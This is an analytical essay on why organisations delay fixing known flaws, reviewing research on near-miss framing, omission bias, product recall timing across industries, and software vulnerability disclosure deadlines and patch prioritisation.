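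The way a near miss is described affects whether people treat it as evidence of safety or of danger. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) presented participants, who had varying real experience of such hazards, with three scenarios: a hurricane approaching a household that might evacuate, a Caribbean cruise in the hurricane season, and a dangerous storm near an oil rig. When participants saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not happen, they underestimated the next danger and took fewer precautions. When the description led them to see it as a disaster that almost happened, the effect reversed and they took more precautions. Tinsley and colleagues used "near miss" only for good outcomes that depended on chance, which excludes disasters averted by skill.

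The researchers call the two readings "resilient" and "vulnerable". An article on PreventionWeb gives the example of a house that escapes a mudslide because of where some trees happen to stand. The owner may conclude that the house is well placed, or that the mud would have hit it if the trees had grown a few metres away. NASA's managers had the same choice when gas burned a third of the way to the depth at which a ring would fail. They described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion showed that something was wrong.

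This suggests that organisations could easily improve incident reports by including what would have happened without the luck. Readers of a report that a pump "froze, restarted, no harm" may conclude that the system is resilient. They are more likely to see it as vulnerable if the report adds that "the patient was on a drug that keeps blood pressure up, and the nurse happened to be in the room". But a skilful writer can make almost any event sound like a narrow escape, and a company with thousands of reports would then face the problem of false alarms again. The description helps only if it conveys a realistic chance of harm.

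The same researchers, in overlapping teams, produced much of this work, including Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. Other researchers have tested related effects. The ratings of the mission manager are an example of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated a classic 1988 experiment on that bias and found it again. Meyer (2012), in *Failing to Learn from Experience about Catastrophes*, put people in a simulated hurricane zone where they could earn money by investing the right amount in protection. They tended to invest too little, even though mistakes cost them money and they had repeated chances to learn, so careless answers to a questionnaire are unlikely to fully explain the findings.

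### Managers deciding on a recall

Ball, Shah and Donohue (2018), in *The decision to recall*, studied people who make recall decisions as part of their work. They interviewed regulators and medical device professionals to identify considerations that might matter, then ran a randomised experiment with 167 managers from a large device maker. The managers read about a defective product and judged how likely they would be to recall it. The researchers varied the facts of the case, including whether a physician could detect the defect before using the device and whether the manager understood its root cause. They then ran a replication with 614 people recruited online.

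Managers were less likely to recall the product when physicians could detect the defect. They were more likely to recall it when they understood the cause. To find out why, the researchers ran a second study, asking 372 online participants about perceived harm and cost. Participants saw a detectable defect as less harmful to patients and less worth the cost of a recall, and the judgement about harm influenced the decision more. Understanding the cause affected the decision through the perceived cost of the recall.

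Relying on physicians can be reasonable, because a defect is less likely to cause harm if they catch nine faulty devices in ten. But the manufacturer may assume a level of vigilance that it has never measured, just as NASA came to rely on the second O-ring. Timing also matters, because a nurse may see that a pump's screen has frozen only after the pump is connected to a patient.

The hesitation over root cause is more worrying when the flaw's risk is unquantified, because the owner often doesn't know the cause either. Shah told Today's Medical Developments that most of the managers were technically minded and wanted to know "why" before taking a step that could cost the firm money and damage its reputation. The FDA does not require a firm to know the cause before a recall, but finding it first can save money. If a recall costs $500 a device, a maker that traces the fault to one batch of 2,000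 pays $1 million instead of the $25 million it would pay to recall all 50,000. If the investigation is short, the saving may far outweigh the expected harm from waiting. But the patients who bear that harm don't share the saving, and nobody can promise that an investigation will be short. The maker could warn every hospital while its engineers look for the cause.

More reflective managers issued fewer recalls. The researchers measured reflectiveness with a test of cognitive reflection, which typically uses puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. They suggest that reflective people look for more information before they decide. Less reflective managers' decisions varied with factors such as their gender, work experience and view of the firm's relationship with the FDA. Whether fewer recalls is an improvement depends on the defects and on whether the information managers wait for will arrive,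 because waiting is dangerous if it won't. Ball and colleagues cite Johnson & Johnson, which the FDA sanctioned in 2010 for recalling products too slowly after many complaints, but also Toyota's recall of almost ten million cars, some of it perhaps unnecessary.

Such differences between managers can affect patients because the law gives managers so much discretion over recalls. Ball writes in The Conversation's *Recalls of medical devices and drugs are up* that firms issue nearly all medical recalls voluntarily.

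### Harm from acting and harm from waiting

Even a manager who takes a flaw seriously may hesitate because the fix could hurt somebody. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 unvaccinated children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. Participants stated the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their own child. If they cared only about the child's survival, they should have accepted any rate below 10 in 10,000. Most set a much lower limit, and those who were reluctant accepted about 5 on average. They showed omission bias, the tendency to treat harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from failing to act.

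A person with this bias gives extra weight to harm caused by the mitigation itself, which raises the break-even probability. A manager may expect more blame for a software update that injures one patient than for leaving in place an old fault that injures two.

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions*, argued that the questions in earlier studies of omission bias had made people look more reluctant to vaccinate than they were. In their own experiment, a clear majority chose to vaccinate when the two risks were equal. People's intentions depended more on which outcome they expected to regret, which led some to vaccinate and others to refuse. Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 21 samples and found an average bias of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger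 for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. The bias therefore seems real on average, but it varies too much to assume that any given manager has it.

Regret may also explain why a visible incident prompts action. In *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (Zeelenberg and colleagues, 2002), participants read about football coaches who either changed their team or kept it the same, and then lost. Participants thought the coach who made changes would feel more regret if the previous match had gone well, but that the coach who changed nothing would feel more regret if the team had lost that match too. Similarly, after a patient dies, leaving the pumps alone can seem harder to justify than changing them, even if one death hardly changes the estimated risk.

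Many people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, a preference called ambiguity aversion. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg published a thought experiment with two urns, one holding 50 red and 50 black balls and the other holding 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No belief about the second urn can justify both preferences, because it cannot hold fewer than 50 red balls and also fewer than 50 black ones. Later experiments have repeatedly found ambiguity aversion in bets of this kind.

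This aversion to unknown odds can lead an organisation either to fix a flaw or to leave it. Suppose a hospital doesn't know how often a frozen pump injures a patient, but has years of records on its spare pumps. A committee with this aversion will switch to the spares. If the only remedy is new software that nobody has used on a ward, and the staff have lived with the freezes for years, the same committee will be inclined to leave the pumps as they are. Long familiarity can make a flaw's risk feel known even though nobody has measured it.

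In one version of Ritov and Baron's vaccine story, the deaths from the vaccine fell on a group of vulnerable children whom no test could identify. People became more reluctant to vaccinate, even though the overall death rate was the same. Describing a group vulnerable to the disease instead made no difference, so missing information affected people's decisions only when it concerned the remedy. If managers think the same way, they will demand more certainty about a fix than about the flaw.

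Other studies show that the size of the risk matters. Viscusi and Chesson (1999), in *Hopes and Fears*, asked 266 business owners and managers about losses whose probability was either precise or uncertain. The respondents disliked uncertainty when the chance of loss was below about 50%, as if fearing the worst, and preferred it above that level, where it left room for hope. An owner who thinks a flaw is probably serious might therefore welcome doubts about the evidence. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2018), in *Ambiguity Aversion Is Not Universal*, tested more than 500 people and found the usual dislike of uncertain probabilities for moderately likely gains. For losses or low probabilities, people were indifferent to the uncertainty or even liked it. This conflicts with the earlier result for unlikely losses, so uncertainty about a rare failure may not make an owner cautious.

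### From scenarios to organisations

Scenario experiments can show that changing one fact changes a decision, which accident reports rarely can. If managers randomly assigned to a case with a known cause are more willing to recall a product, differences between their firms or regulators cannot explain why. The effects also appeared among NASA staff and device managers, so they are hard to dismiss as students' mistakes, though all the device managers worked for one company.

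But an experiment also leaves out much of what slows a real response. The participant sees one defect, already labelled as a problem, and has time to think about it. Shuttle engineers dealt with anomalies on many parts on every mission, and some looked more serious than erosion. Experiments also usually record one person's choice, while at NASA a conclusion passed through several levels of review. A group might correct an individual's mistake, or approve it repeatedly until nobody thought to question it. And because Ball and colleagues measured the likelihood of a recall, their results cannot show how long a missing root cause delays a response.

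Records from real organisations can show whether an effect found in experiments also occurs outside them. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, examined US airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines improved after their own accidents, other companies' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without a clear sign of danger. This agrees with the experiments on framing, although the data cannot show what managers were thinking. Tinsley argues that poor leadership sometimes stops organisations from learning from near misses, but that more basic psychology also plays a part.

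## What product recall statistics show about delay

Recall records can show how long firms took to act, which the experiment with device managers could not. US regulators publish thousands of these records for cars, toys, food and medical products. Researchers have used them to find out which defects firms are slow to issue recalls for. The reasons are harder to establish, partly because researchers measure delay from different starting points.

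### How researchers measure delay

Several of these studies use survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. In recall research, a defect "survives" until the firm recalls the product. The hazard is the chance of a recall in the next month if none has happened yet. If firms know of 100 defects and issue recalls for ten in the first month, the hazard is 10%. If they issue recalls for nine of the remaining 90 in the second month, the hazard is still 10%, even though the number of recalls has fallen.

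A hazard ratio compares the hazards of two groups. Suppose the monthly hazard of a recall is 10% for defects with a known cause and 5% for the rest, which gives a hazard ratio of 2. After six months, about 53% of the first group and 74% of the second would still not have led to a recall. If the hazards never changed, the average time to a recall would be 10 months in the first group and 20 in the second.

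Survival analysis can also use unfinished cases, which an ordinary average leaves out. If a firm has spent 18 months on a defect without deciding whether to recall the product, the analysis counts those 18 months as time without a recall.

No method can count defects that are missing from the data, and their absence can make careful firms look negligent. Suppose a car maker learns of 100 severe defects and 100 mild ones, and half of each kind are easy to diagnose. It recalls all the easy cases after three months. It recalls the hard severe cases after 21 months but drops the hard mild ones. In the recall records, severe defects take 12 months on average and mild ones take three. The maker seems to neglect severe defects, although it recalls twice as many of them as mild ones.

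### Severe defects

The best-known finding on recall delay is that car makers took longer to recall cars with more severe problems. Eilert and colleagues (2017) reported it in *Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?*, based on 381 investigations by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, from 1999 to 2012. *The Recall Decision Exposed* (Astvansh, Ball and Josefy, 2021) reports that these investigations were associated with 201 recalls, and that Eilert and colleagues measured delay from the day NHTSA opened a formal investigation to the day the maker filed its recall report.

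*Management of Product Recall in the Automobile Industry* (Jia, 2024) describes how such an investigation works. Drivers complain to NHTSA, which decides whether to investigate. If it finds a safety defect, it asks the maker for a recall. If the maker refuses, NHTSA may hold a public hearing and order a recall, which the maker can challenge in court. The maker can end the process at any point by recalling the cars voluntarily.

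The link between severity and delay was weaker for brands with a reputation for reliability and for brands that had recently had severe recalls, and stronger for more diverse brands. Satish Jayachandran, one of the researchers, offered two explanations for the delay in an article from his university, *Moore School research finds more severe product issues typically delay recalls* (Vath, 2017). A severe problem needs more investigation, because engineers have to find out what went wrong and make sure the remedy fixes it. He also thought that nobody wants to own up to such a problem, so people inside the company communicate less well about it.

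The differences between brands have more than one possible explanation. A maker with recent severe recalls may have become better at investigating, or it may expect the regulator to be less patient. A brand with a diverse product range may have more models to check, or more departments that can blame each other.

A later toy study by Muralidharan, Bapuji and Hora gives some support to both explanations. Among toys with severe hazards, MacEwan University (2021) reports, recalls took longer when the defect was in the design, which firms do themselves and are directly responsible for. The researchers suggested in Canadian Manufacturing's *Parents should do research on toy recalls before buying Christmas gifts* that firms in this position prefer to investigate in detail and assess accountability before announcing a recall. Recalls of expensive toys also took longer, which points to a third explanation,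 the cost of the remedy.

The car finding could also result from which recalls the study included. Eilert and colleagues left out recalls that makers launched without a formal investigation. If makers quickly recall cars with severe and obvious defects, NHTSA has no reason to investigate them, and the severe cases left in the study are the puzzling or disputed ones. The finding is therefore good evidence about defects that reach a formal investigation, but weak evidence that makers respond more slowly to severe defects in general.

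Jia also found that recalls of more severe defects took longer, by roughly 70 to 80 days for a typical difference in severity (one standard deviation). But the severity score combines the numbers of complaints, investigations, crashes, injuries and deaths linked to a recall. A slow recall leaves more time for these to accumulate, so delay could itself raise the score.

Eilert and colleagues also found that a company's shares suffered more the longer it took to issue a recall. This should encourage prompt recalls, but the evidence is mixed. *Product Recall*, a review of marketing research by Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, lists the same study among those in which the average investor reaction to a recall was not significant. The two results could both hold if investors punish late recalls and largely ignore early ones. *Recall Campaign Timing* (2025), which covers US car recalls from 2010 to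 2015, reports that firms benefited from delaying their recalls relative to competitors, though with diminishing returns, but that going first had advantages for sales.

### Design flaws and injuries

Hora, Bapuji and Roth (2011), in *Safety Hazard and Time to Recall*, analysed 528 US toy recalls by 216 firms between 1993 and 2008. Their source did not give when a firm learned of a defect, so they measured the time from a toy's first sale to its recall.

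strategy+business' *Shortening the Time Line for a Recall* gives the main results. Design flaws, such as small magnets that a child could pry loose and swallow, accounted for 76% of the recalls. They took about 130 days longer than manufacturing faults, such as lead paint. Toy companies issued more than half of the recalls and were much slower than retailers or even distributors. Recalls that came before any reported injury or damage took about 750 days, some 150 days longer than recalls that followed harm.

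The researchers think that public reports of injuries create urgency, while investors may treat a preventive recall as an admission of guilt. Both may be true, but the figures would probably look similar even if neither mattered. A recall two years after a toy goes on sale counts as preventive only if the toy has hurt nobody in that time. A more dangerous toy is likely to hurt somebody sooner, and its recall then counts as a response to harm. The 150 days may therefore reflect how dangerous the toys were rather than how quickly the firms reacted.

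The finding that recalls are slower for design flaws than for manufacturing faults is easier to trust. Although Astvansh and colleagues summarise it the other way round, Georgia Tech reports that earlier work by Hora and Bapuji also found much faster recalls for manufacturing faults. Ni and Huang (2017) found the same pattern in cars. They timed recalls from the discovery of the defect, so slow discovery cannot fully explain the difference.

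Manufacturing faults are often easier to trace than design flaws. A raw material usually comes from one source, and a problem such as lead paint tends to affect several firms at once. A firm that announces a design flaw has to blame itself and may reveal details of the design to competitors. The statistics don't show how much each of these reasons contributes to the delay. They also don't show whether retailers recall toys faster because they are closer to customers or because they did not design the toys.

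### Dates from the manufacturers

US law requires car makers to send NHTSA a chronology of the main events that led to each recall. Twelve research assistants spent four months going through 82,785 files, and Astvansh and colleagues used these documents to build a data set of 2,120 recalls by 27 car makers from 2009 to 2018. They took the first date in each chronology as the date the firm became aware of the defect. Measuring from first sale, or from the start of a regulator's investigation, does not show how long a firm knew about a defect.

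Makers took an average of 282 days from that date to the recall. Company averages ranged from 124 days at Jaguar to 733 at Suzuki. Individual recalls at General Motors took anywhere from five days to 2,581, or about seven years.

In one of the chronologies, a brake disc failed on 2 June 2009 while staff were driving a car at a BMW plant. Engineers found that a problem with the production tools could crack the discs, and they used lot information on the discs to identify the affected cars. BMW had this evidence before it knew of any accident on the road, and it decided on a recall 16 days after the failure.

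Larger recalls took longer. Recalls of fewer than 100 vehicles took 125 days on average, while those of more than 500,000 took 571. A maker may hesitate over a more expensive recall, and a problem that affects many car models may take longer to investigate. But delay can also enlarge a recall, because the maker may keep selling cars with the defect, as in the model by Mao and colleagues.

Recalls that NHTSA influenced or ordered were slower than voluntary ones in nine of the ten years. Astvansh and colleagues suggest that NHTSA may step in after a maker has delayed. If so, the figures do not show that regulatory pressure is ineffective, because NHTSA applies it to cases that are already late. Voluntary recalls were also slightly faster in a simple comparison of Jia's data, but they took about 96 to 174 days longer after Jia allowed for other differences between the recalls, such as the age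 of the cars. The effect of regulatory pressure therefore remains unclear.

Firms report their own awareness dates, and a firm that fears a penalty for delay has a reason to choose a late one. To check these dates, Astvansh and colleagues searched more than 1.6 million complaints to NHTSA for descriptions of the same defect before the maker's first awareness date. They found such a complaint for only 21 of the 2,120 recalls, and using the earlier dates added 4.5 days to the average delay.

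This is reassuring about complaints to the regulator, but less so about evidence inside a company, because the check would not detect an engineer's memo or an early warranty claim that a maker left out of its chronology. Even so, these dates come much closer to measuring response time than an investigation date does. Toyota had the shortest average delay in the study by Eilert and colleagues, 214 days from the start of an investigation. In the newer data, its average is 429 days from awareness, one of the longer ones. The two samples differ in other ways, including the years they cover, but a maker that responds quickly once an investigation starts may have known about the defect long before then.

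### Clear and ambiguous complaints

Jia's Trinity College Dublin thesis is the closest statistical test of how firms respond to a flaw they do not yet understand. It uses 991 US recalls of vehicles and vehicle equipment between 1993 and 2019. Jia compared the text of drivers' complaints to NHTSA with the time from the first complaint to the recall, which averaged 1,096 days.

Jia scored each recall's relevance from 0 to 1 according to how closely the wording of the complaints matched the description of the defect in the recall report. Recalls that scored one standard deviation (0.139) higher came about 111 days sooner, roughly a tenth of the average delay. A full point corresponds to about 802 days, but hardly any two recalls differ by that much. When Jia allowed for lasting differences between manufacturers, the 111-day difference fell to about 95 days. The association was stronger when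 several brands shared the faulty component, which would make the recall more complicated and expensive.

The second part concerns ambiguity. Jia sorted the signs of a defect in the complaints into categories and measured their variety with Blau's index, which is zero if every sign belongs to one category and rises as the signs spread across more of them. Signs spread evenly across five categories give an index of 0.8. Recalls were slower when the signs were more varied, and this effect was stronger when the complaints described a more severe defect or came from more diverse sources.

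Jia attributes this to ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds. But engineers also need longer to find a fault if some drivers report stalling, others smoke and others a strange noise. Either cause would produce the same delay. The variety of complaints also measures doubt about what is wrong, rather than about how often it happens or how much harm it does. A company might understand a defect perfectly and still have no idea how often it occurs, and Jia's result provides little evidence about that situation.

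Jia linked complaints to recalls by manufacturer, make, model, model year and component, which can also match a complaint to a recall for a different defect. In an example from Astvansh and colleagues, the owner of a BMW complained in 2005 that an automatic door had caught her finger, and in 2012 BMW recalled cars of the same series because a door might appear closed without being latched. Both records concern door latches, but they describe different defects, so measuring from the complaint to the recall would give a misleading delay of seven years.

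Mistaken matches of this kind could alone produce the first finding. An unrelated complaint can arrive years before the real defect appears, so it tends to have a low relevance score and a long apparent delay. Jia repeated the analysis with several other measures and statistical methods, but they all relied on the same matched complaints. The score also depends on hindsight, because the maker wrote the description of the defect after finding it. The result on ambiguity has a similar weakness, since a slow recall leaves more time for varied complaints to accumulate. Both findings are plausible and agree with the experiment on device managers, but they still need to be tested with complaints that a reader has checked and with the dates when makers became aware of the defects.

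Other outside signals may speed up recalls. Gao and colleagues (2022), whose work Jia summarises, found that drugs with more discussion of adverse reactions on social media had a higher hazard of recall. The posts may have helped firms and regulators detect a problem, or the publicity may have put pressure on them to act.

### Who decides

If firms delay recalls because nobody wants to take the blame, recalls should become more common when a new chief executive can blame a predecessor. Mayo, Ball and Mills tested this on 584 voluntary recalls of consumer products by 125 US-listed firms between 1992 and 2016. The firms appointed 307 new chief executives in that period. Carrier Management reports that recalls were 77% more likely in roughly the first three years of a chief executive's tenure than later (a hazard ratio of about 1.77). The effect was stronger when the previous chief executive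 had left in poor circumstances.

This is better evidence of reluctance to accept blame than the finding on severity, because a defect does not become easier to diagnose when the chief executive changes. But there are other possible explanations. A new chief executive may review old problems that the previous management had stopped noticing. A company in trouble may be more likely both to replace its chief executive and to have sold defective products. The researchers also measured how often firms issued recalls, not how long the firms had known about the defects, and could not tell whether the chief executives were aware of this pattern in their behaviour.

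Mills argues that the Consumer Product Safety Commission should make delay harder by collecting the dates when companies became aware of defects, as the FDA does for the medical products it regulates. He puts the average time from awareness to recall for those products at about 90 days.

*The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak and colleagues, 2021) covers 92 listed medical product firms from 2002 to 2013. Firms with more women on the board recalled products with the most severe defects sooner and issued more recalls for minor defects. Women directors may have pressed for faster action, but firms that appoint more women may also differ in other ways, such as how seriously they already take safety.

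The regulator's inspectors may also affect delay. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) found that plant inspections predicted later recalls, but became unreliable as an inspector gained experience of the same site. Familiarity may have led inspectors to overlook warning signs, as it did at NASA, though the study did not examine the speed of a response.

### Findings that recur

Firms can be slow to recall food even after they have learned exactly what is wrong. Lawson, Potter and colleagues studied 407 pairs of US food suppliers and manufacturers from 2004 to 2013. They measured the time between a supplier announcing a recall and the manufacturer recalling its own products. According to Food Safety News' *Study finds FDA data shows recall response time is affected by distance*, manufacturers were slower when they were far from the supplier and when the same recall affected more firms. They were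 faster when they had experience of recalls or worked in a related industry.

In 2009 a company in Washington State, whose supplier was more than 2,000 miles away in Georgia, took more than a month to clear contaminated peanuts from its lines and issue a recall. Lawson explains that manufacturers with distant suppliers hold larger stocks, so they have more goods to inspect in more places. Such a firm would benefit more from better records of where each batch went than from stronger evidence of the danger.

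The table compares the conditions that researchers have linked to the timing or number of recalls.

| Condition | Association | Industries |
|---|---|---|
| The defect is in the design | Slower | Toys, cars |
| The recall affects more products or firms | Slower | Cars, food |
| The defect is more severe | Slower | Cars |
| The firm has recalled products before | Usually faster, but slower for toys with severe hazards | Cars, food, toys |
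| People have reported harm publicly | Faster | Toys, drugs |
| Complaints are ambiguous | Slower | Cars (one thesis) |
| The chief executive is new | More recalls | Consumer products (one study) |
| More women sit on the board | Faster for severe defects | Medical products (one study) |

The first two rows have the broadest support. The results on design flaws and the experiment on device managers together suggest that firms act sooner when they can find the cause and identify the affected products.

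Car makers do not reliably recall more severe defects sooner, at least once a defect has reached a formal investigation. Experience of recalls can make a firm faster or slower to carry out the next one, perhaps because it teaches the firm both how to run a recall and how much one costs. Publicity may speed up recalls, but Ni and Huang found that car makers were slower when the first report of a defect came from outside the company. An outside report may draw attention to a defect without giving engineers the information they need to trace it.

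Astvansh, Antia and Tellis note that no meta-analysis has combined the results on the causes and consequences of recalls, and that marketing researchers have used only US data, although regulators in Europe, Canada, Australia and New Zealand also publish recall records. Their records would offer a useful test, because the same car can have the same defect under different regulators.

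## What software repair statistics show about deadlines and disclosure

Software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use to break into a system or damage it, leave a fuller public record than faults in cars or toys. A publicly reported vulnerability normally gets an entry in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) List, an international register that records the publication date, the affected products and often who found the flaw. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, counts 176,384 entries between January 2024 and October 2026.

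Vulnerabilities are also unusually good examples of known but unquantified flaws. Engineers can usually reproduce the fault and list the versions that contain it, but the danger depends on whether an attacker decides to use it. By Mosk's figures, attackers used about 1% of vulnerabilities within three months of publication, not counting undetected attacks. A company with 100 unpatched vulnerabilities can guess that attackers somewhere will soon use one of them, but it can't tell which.

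The company could install all 100 patches, but each takes staff time and often a restart, and some go wrong. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI and software security, cites earlier studies in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely and 3% of automated updates broke the build. The build is the step that turns source code into a working program, and breaking it is a fairly mild failure because developers usually notice before customers do. Neither figure measures how often a patch introduces a new fault that customers discover.

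### Writing a patch and installing it

With most software, one organisation writes the patch and another installs it. Statistics on vendors usually stop when the patch is released, while statistics on users start when a patch appears or when a scan detects the flaw. Neither covers the whole response time, from the vendor's first evidence of the flaw to the protection of the user's machine.

Installing a patch can take longer than writing it. Lbath and colleagues cite research finding that a patch for software on company computers could take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines. They also cite measurements of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, in which half had the patch after 27 days if updates installed silently and after 41 days if somebody had to install them. The programs may have differed in other ways, but updates plausibly arrive sooner when nobody has to decide to install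 them.

The usual remedies for the two delays also differ. Researchers pressure vendors by publishing flaws or threatening to, and governments pressure users by setting deadlines for installing patches.

### Whether publicity makes vendors faster

The best-known test of whether publicity speeds up repairs is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010). It applied survival analysis, the method used for recalls, to the time vendors took to release patches. Public disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if disclosure raised a vendor's monthly chance of patching a flaw from 10% to 25%, the average wait would fall from ten months to four.

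Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post that reanalyses data on flaws from 2001 to 2003, finds that public flaws went unpatched for longer than private ones. The post suggests that people who find dangerous flaws tend to report them privately, and that vendors fix dangerous flaws first. A comparison that ignores severity would then make secrecy seem to speed up repair.

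The post also fits a model that accounts for severity, and concludes that patches for privately reported flaws took about 35% longer on average. This conclusion is doubtful because a positive coefficient in this type of model means a quicker patch, and the average effect of private reporting is positive. If the variable means what the post says it means, vendors patched privately reported flaws sooner. The post itself calls the model's quality very poor, so the model neither confirms nor refutes the original result. That result still needs a test on newer data, because vendors now receive far more reports and many can update their customers' machines automatically.

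### Deadlines

Most researchers now use a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor and publishes the details after a fix or when an agreed period ends, commonly 90 days. A deadline is useful when nobody knows the risk, because it applies without an estimate of that risk. The vendor knows when its customers will learn of the flaw, even if it doubts that anyone will attack it.

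Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made the 90-day deadline well known. According to Lbath and colleagues, the team reported 376 flaws to vendors between 2019 and 2021, and the vendors had fixed 351 of them (93%) by February 2022. That figure includes fixes made after the deadline, and nobody knows how many flaws the same vendors would have fixed without one.

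The Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to vendors, gives them 120 days to fix each flaw. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its 14,738 published advisories. For flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but it is based on 28 fixes over six weeks.

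The researchers conclude that vendors have kept meeting the deadline. But with a median of 119 days, nearly half of the fixes may have been late, and the calculation leaves out flaws that vendors never fixed. The medians do show that the typical repair time has barely changed in a decade.

Vendors may also use most of the time they have. In the Zero Day Initiative reports that Mosk studied, vendors had fixed about a third of the flaws within 90 days. If a 120-day limit encourages vendors to finish around day 110, a shorter limit might produce faster patches, but it might also produce worse patches or more missed deadlines. No one has tested this by assigning deadlines at random. Lbath and colleagues found that Google fixed outside reports about its Chrome browser in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Chrome is one product with a large security team, so many of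 the vendors in the Initiative's reports may be unable to match this speed.

How a report reaches the owner may matter as much as the deadline. The table gives some of the shares Lbath and colleagues collected.

| Programme | How the owner learns of the flaws | Flaws reported | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | Selected reports from Google's researchers | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, to October 2026 | Selected reports from Google's AI agent | 87 | 94% |
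| OSS-Fuzz, to 2021 | Automated testing built into the owner's own work | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| syzbot, 2019–2023 | Automated reports in bulk to Linux developers | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Anthropic, to November 2026 | Bulk reports that a firm had reviewed | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, to November 2026 | Bulk reports without that review | 3,216 | 5% |

Owners fixed most of the flaws reported through a selective programme or found in their own testing, but few of those reported in bulk. A selected report is more likely to describe a real and serious flaw, and a small volunteer team can handle ten reports more easily than a thousand. The programmes also differ in what they test, and owners have had less time to fix the newest reports, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from how the flaws were reported. But syzbot's share of flaws fixed was already low before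 AI systems began to find flaws in large numbers, so AI did not create the problem.

### What publication does for attackers

The main objection to disclosure is that attackers read the same reports as vendors. Mosk cites earlier research in which attacks on a flaw increased by several orders of magnitude after the flaw became public. If publishing an unpatched flaw cuts the average wait for a patch from ten months to four, as in the example above, it reduces the total number of attacks before the patch only if the monthly rate stays below two and a half times its previous level. A hundredfold increase would leave that vendor's customers much worse off.

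This is a strong argument against publishing every flaw immediately. It is a weaker argument against a deadline, because the threat of publication can make a vendor fix a flaw sooner without anyone publishing it unpatched. The finder still has to publish an unpatched flaw occasionally, or vendors will stop believing the threat. Each time, that vendor's customers are put at risk to keep the threat credible for everyone else's benefit.

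Secrecy also protects customers only if attackers don't already know of the flaw. If they do, it mainly keeps defenders uninformed. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which attacks on undisclosed flaws had lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure. They also looked at flaws that the US government listed as exploited within 90 days of publication. In each year from 2022 to 2026, 24% to 30% of these were on the list by the day of publication.

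Anyone who waits 90 days to publish a flaw also assumes that nobody else will find it in that time. Lbath and colleagues quote an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of secret flaws each year, or roughly 1.4% in 90 days. AI may have made this figure obsolete. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language used for websites, within six weeks of each other, and attackers tried to use it before the agreed publication date. The developers of Linux now ask people to treat any bug found with an AI model as already public. If rediscovery becomes common, a long deadline will give vendors more time without giving customers much protection.

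### Choosing what to fix first

An organisation that uses software from hundreds of vendors has to decide which patches to install first, usually without an estimate of the risk from each flaw. The oldest aid is a severity score from 0 to 10, which rates how much damage a flaw allows and how easily an attacker could reach it. Scores of 7 or more count as high or critical. Like the advice to judge faults in medical software by severity alone, the score doesn't take into account how likely the damage is.

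Severity scores have also become less useful for choosing which flaws to fix first. Lbath and colleagues found that 56% of scored vulnerabilities published from July to October 2026 were high or critical, up from 46% in 2025. October alone had 16,949 new entries, so a rule to fix high and critical flaws first would prioritise roughly 9,500 of them.

Another aid is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. This is closer to the p of the break-even rule, but it covers attacks anywhere, so a company still has to judge its own exposure. Suppose a flaw has a score of 2%, a break-in would cost the company $1 million, and patching would cost $5,000 in downtime. If attackers who use the flaw are certain to hit this company, the expected loss is $20,000 and the patch is worth installing now. If they have only a one-in-ten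 chance of reaching it, the expected loss is $2,000 and the patch can wait for the next maintenance day.

In November 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) introduced a simpler rule, which requires federal civilian agencies to fix each flaw in its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities by a due date. According to Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?*, a flaw qualifies if it has a CVE number, attackers have used it and a remedy exists. A manager therefore only has to check whether the flaw is on the list and when the fix is due. But because flaws are listed only after attackers have used them, an agency that acts only on the list will always be too late to help the first victim. The list also puts little pressure on vendors, since it includes only flaws that already have a remedy.

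CISA's *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* gives time limits of 15 days for systems that face the internet and 25 days for others, though Dark Reading reports due dates ranging from one week to six months. Organisations fix listed flaws sooner than others, but estimates of the difference vary widely. Bitsight's *A Global View of CISA KEV Catalog* (2024), which is based on the security company's scans, found that organisations fixed half of the listed flaws within 175 days and half of the others within 621 days. CISA puts the difference in average repair time at nine days, or 36 days for internet-facing flaws. The two sources cover different organisations and use different types of average, so their figures don't strictly contradict each other.

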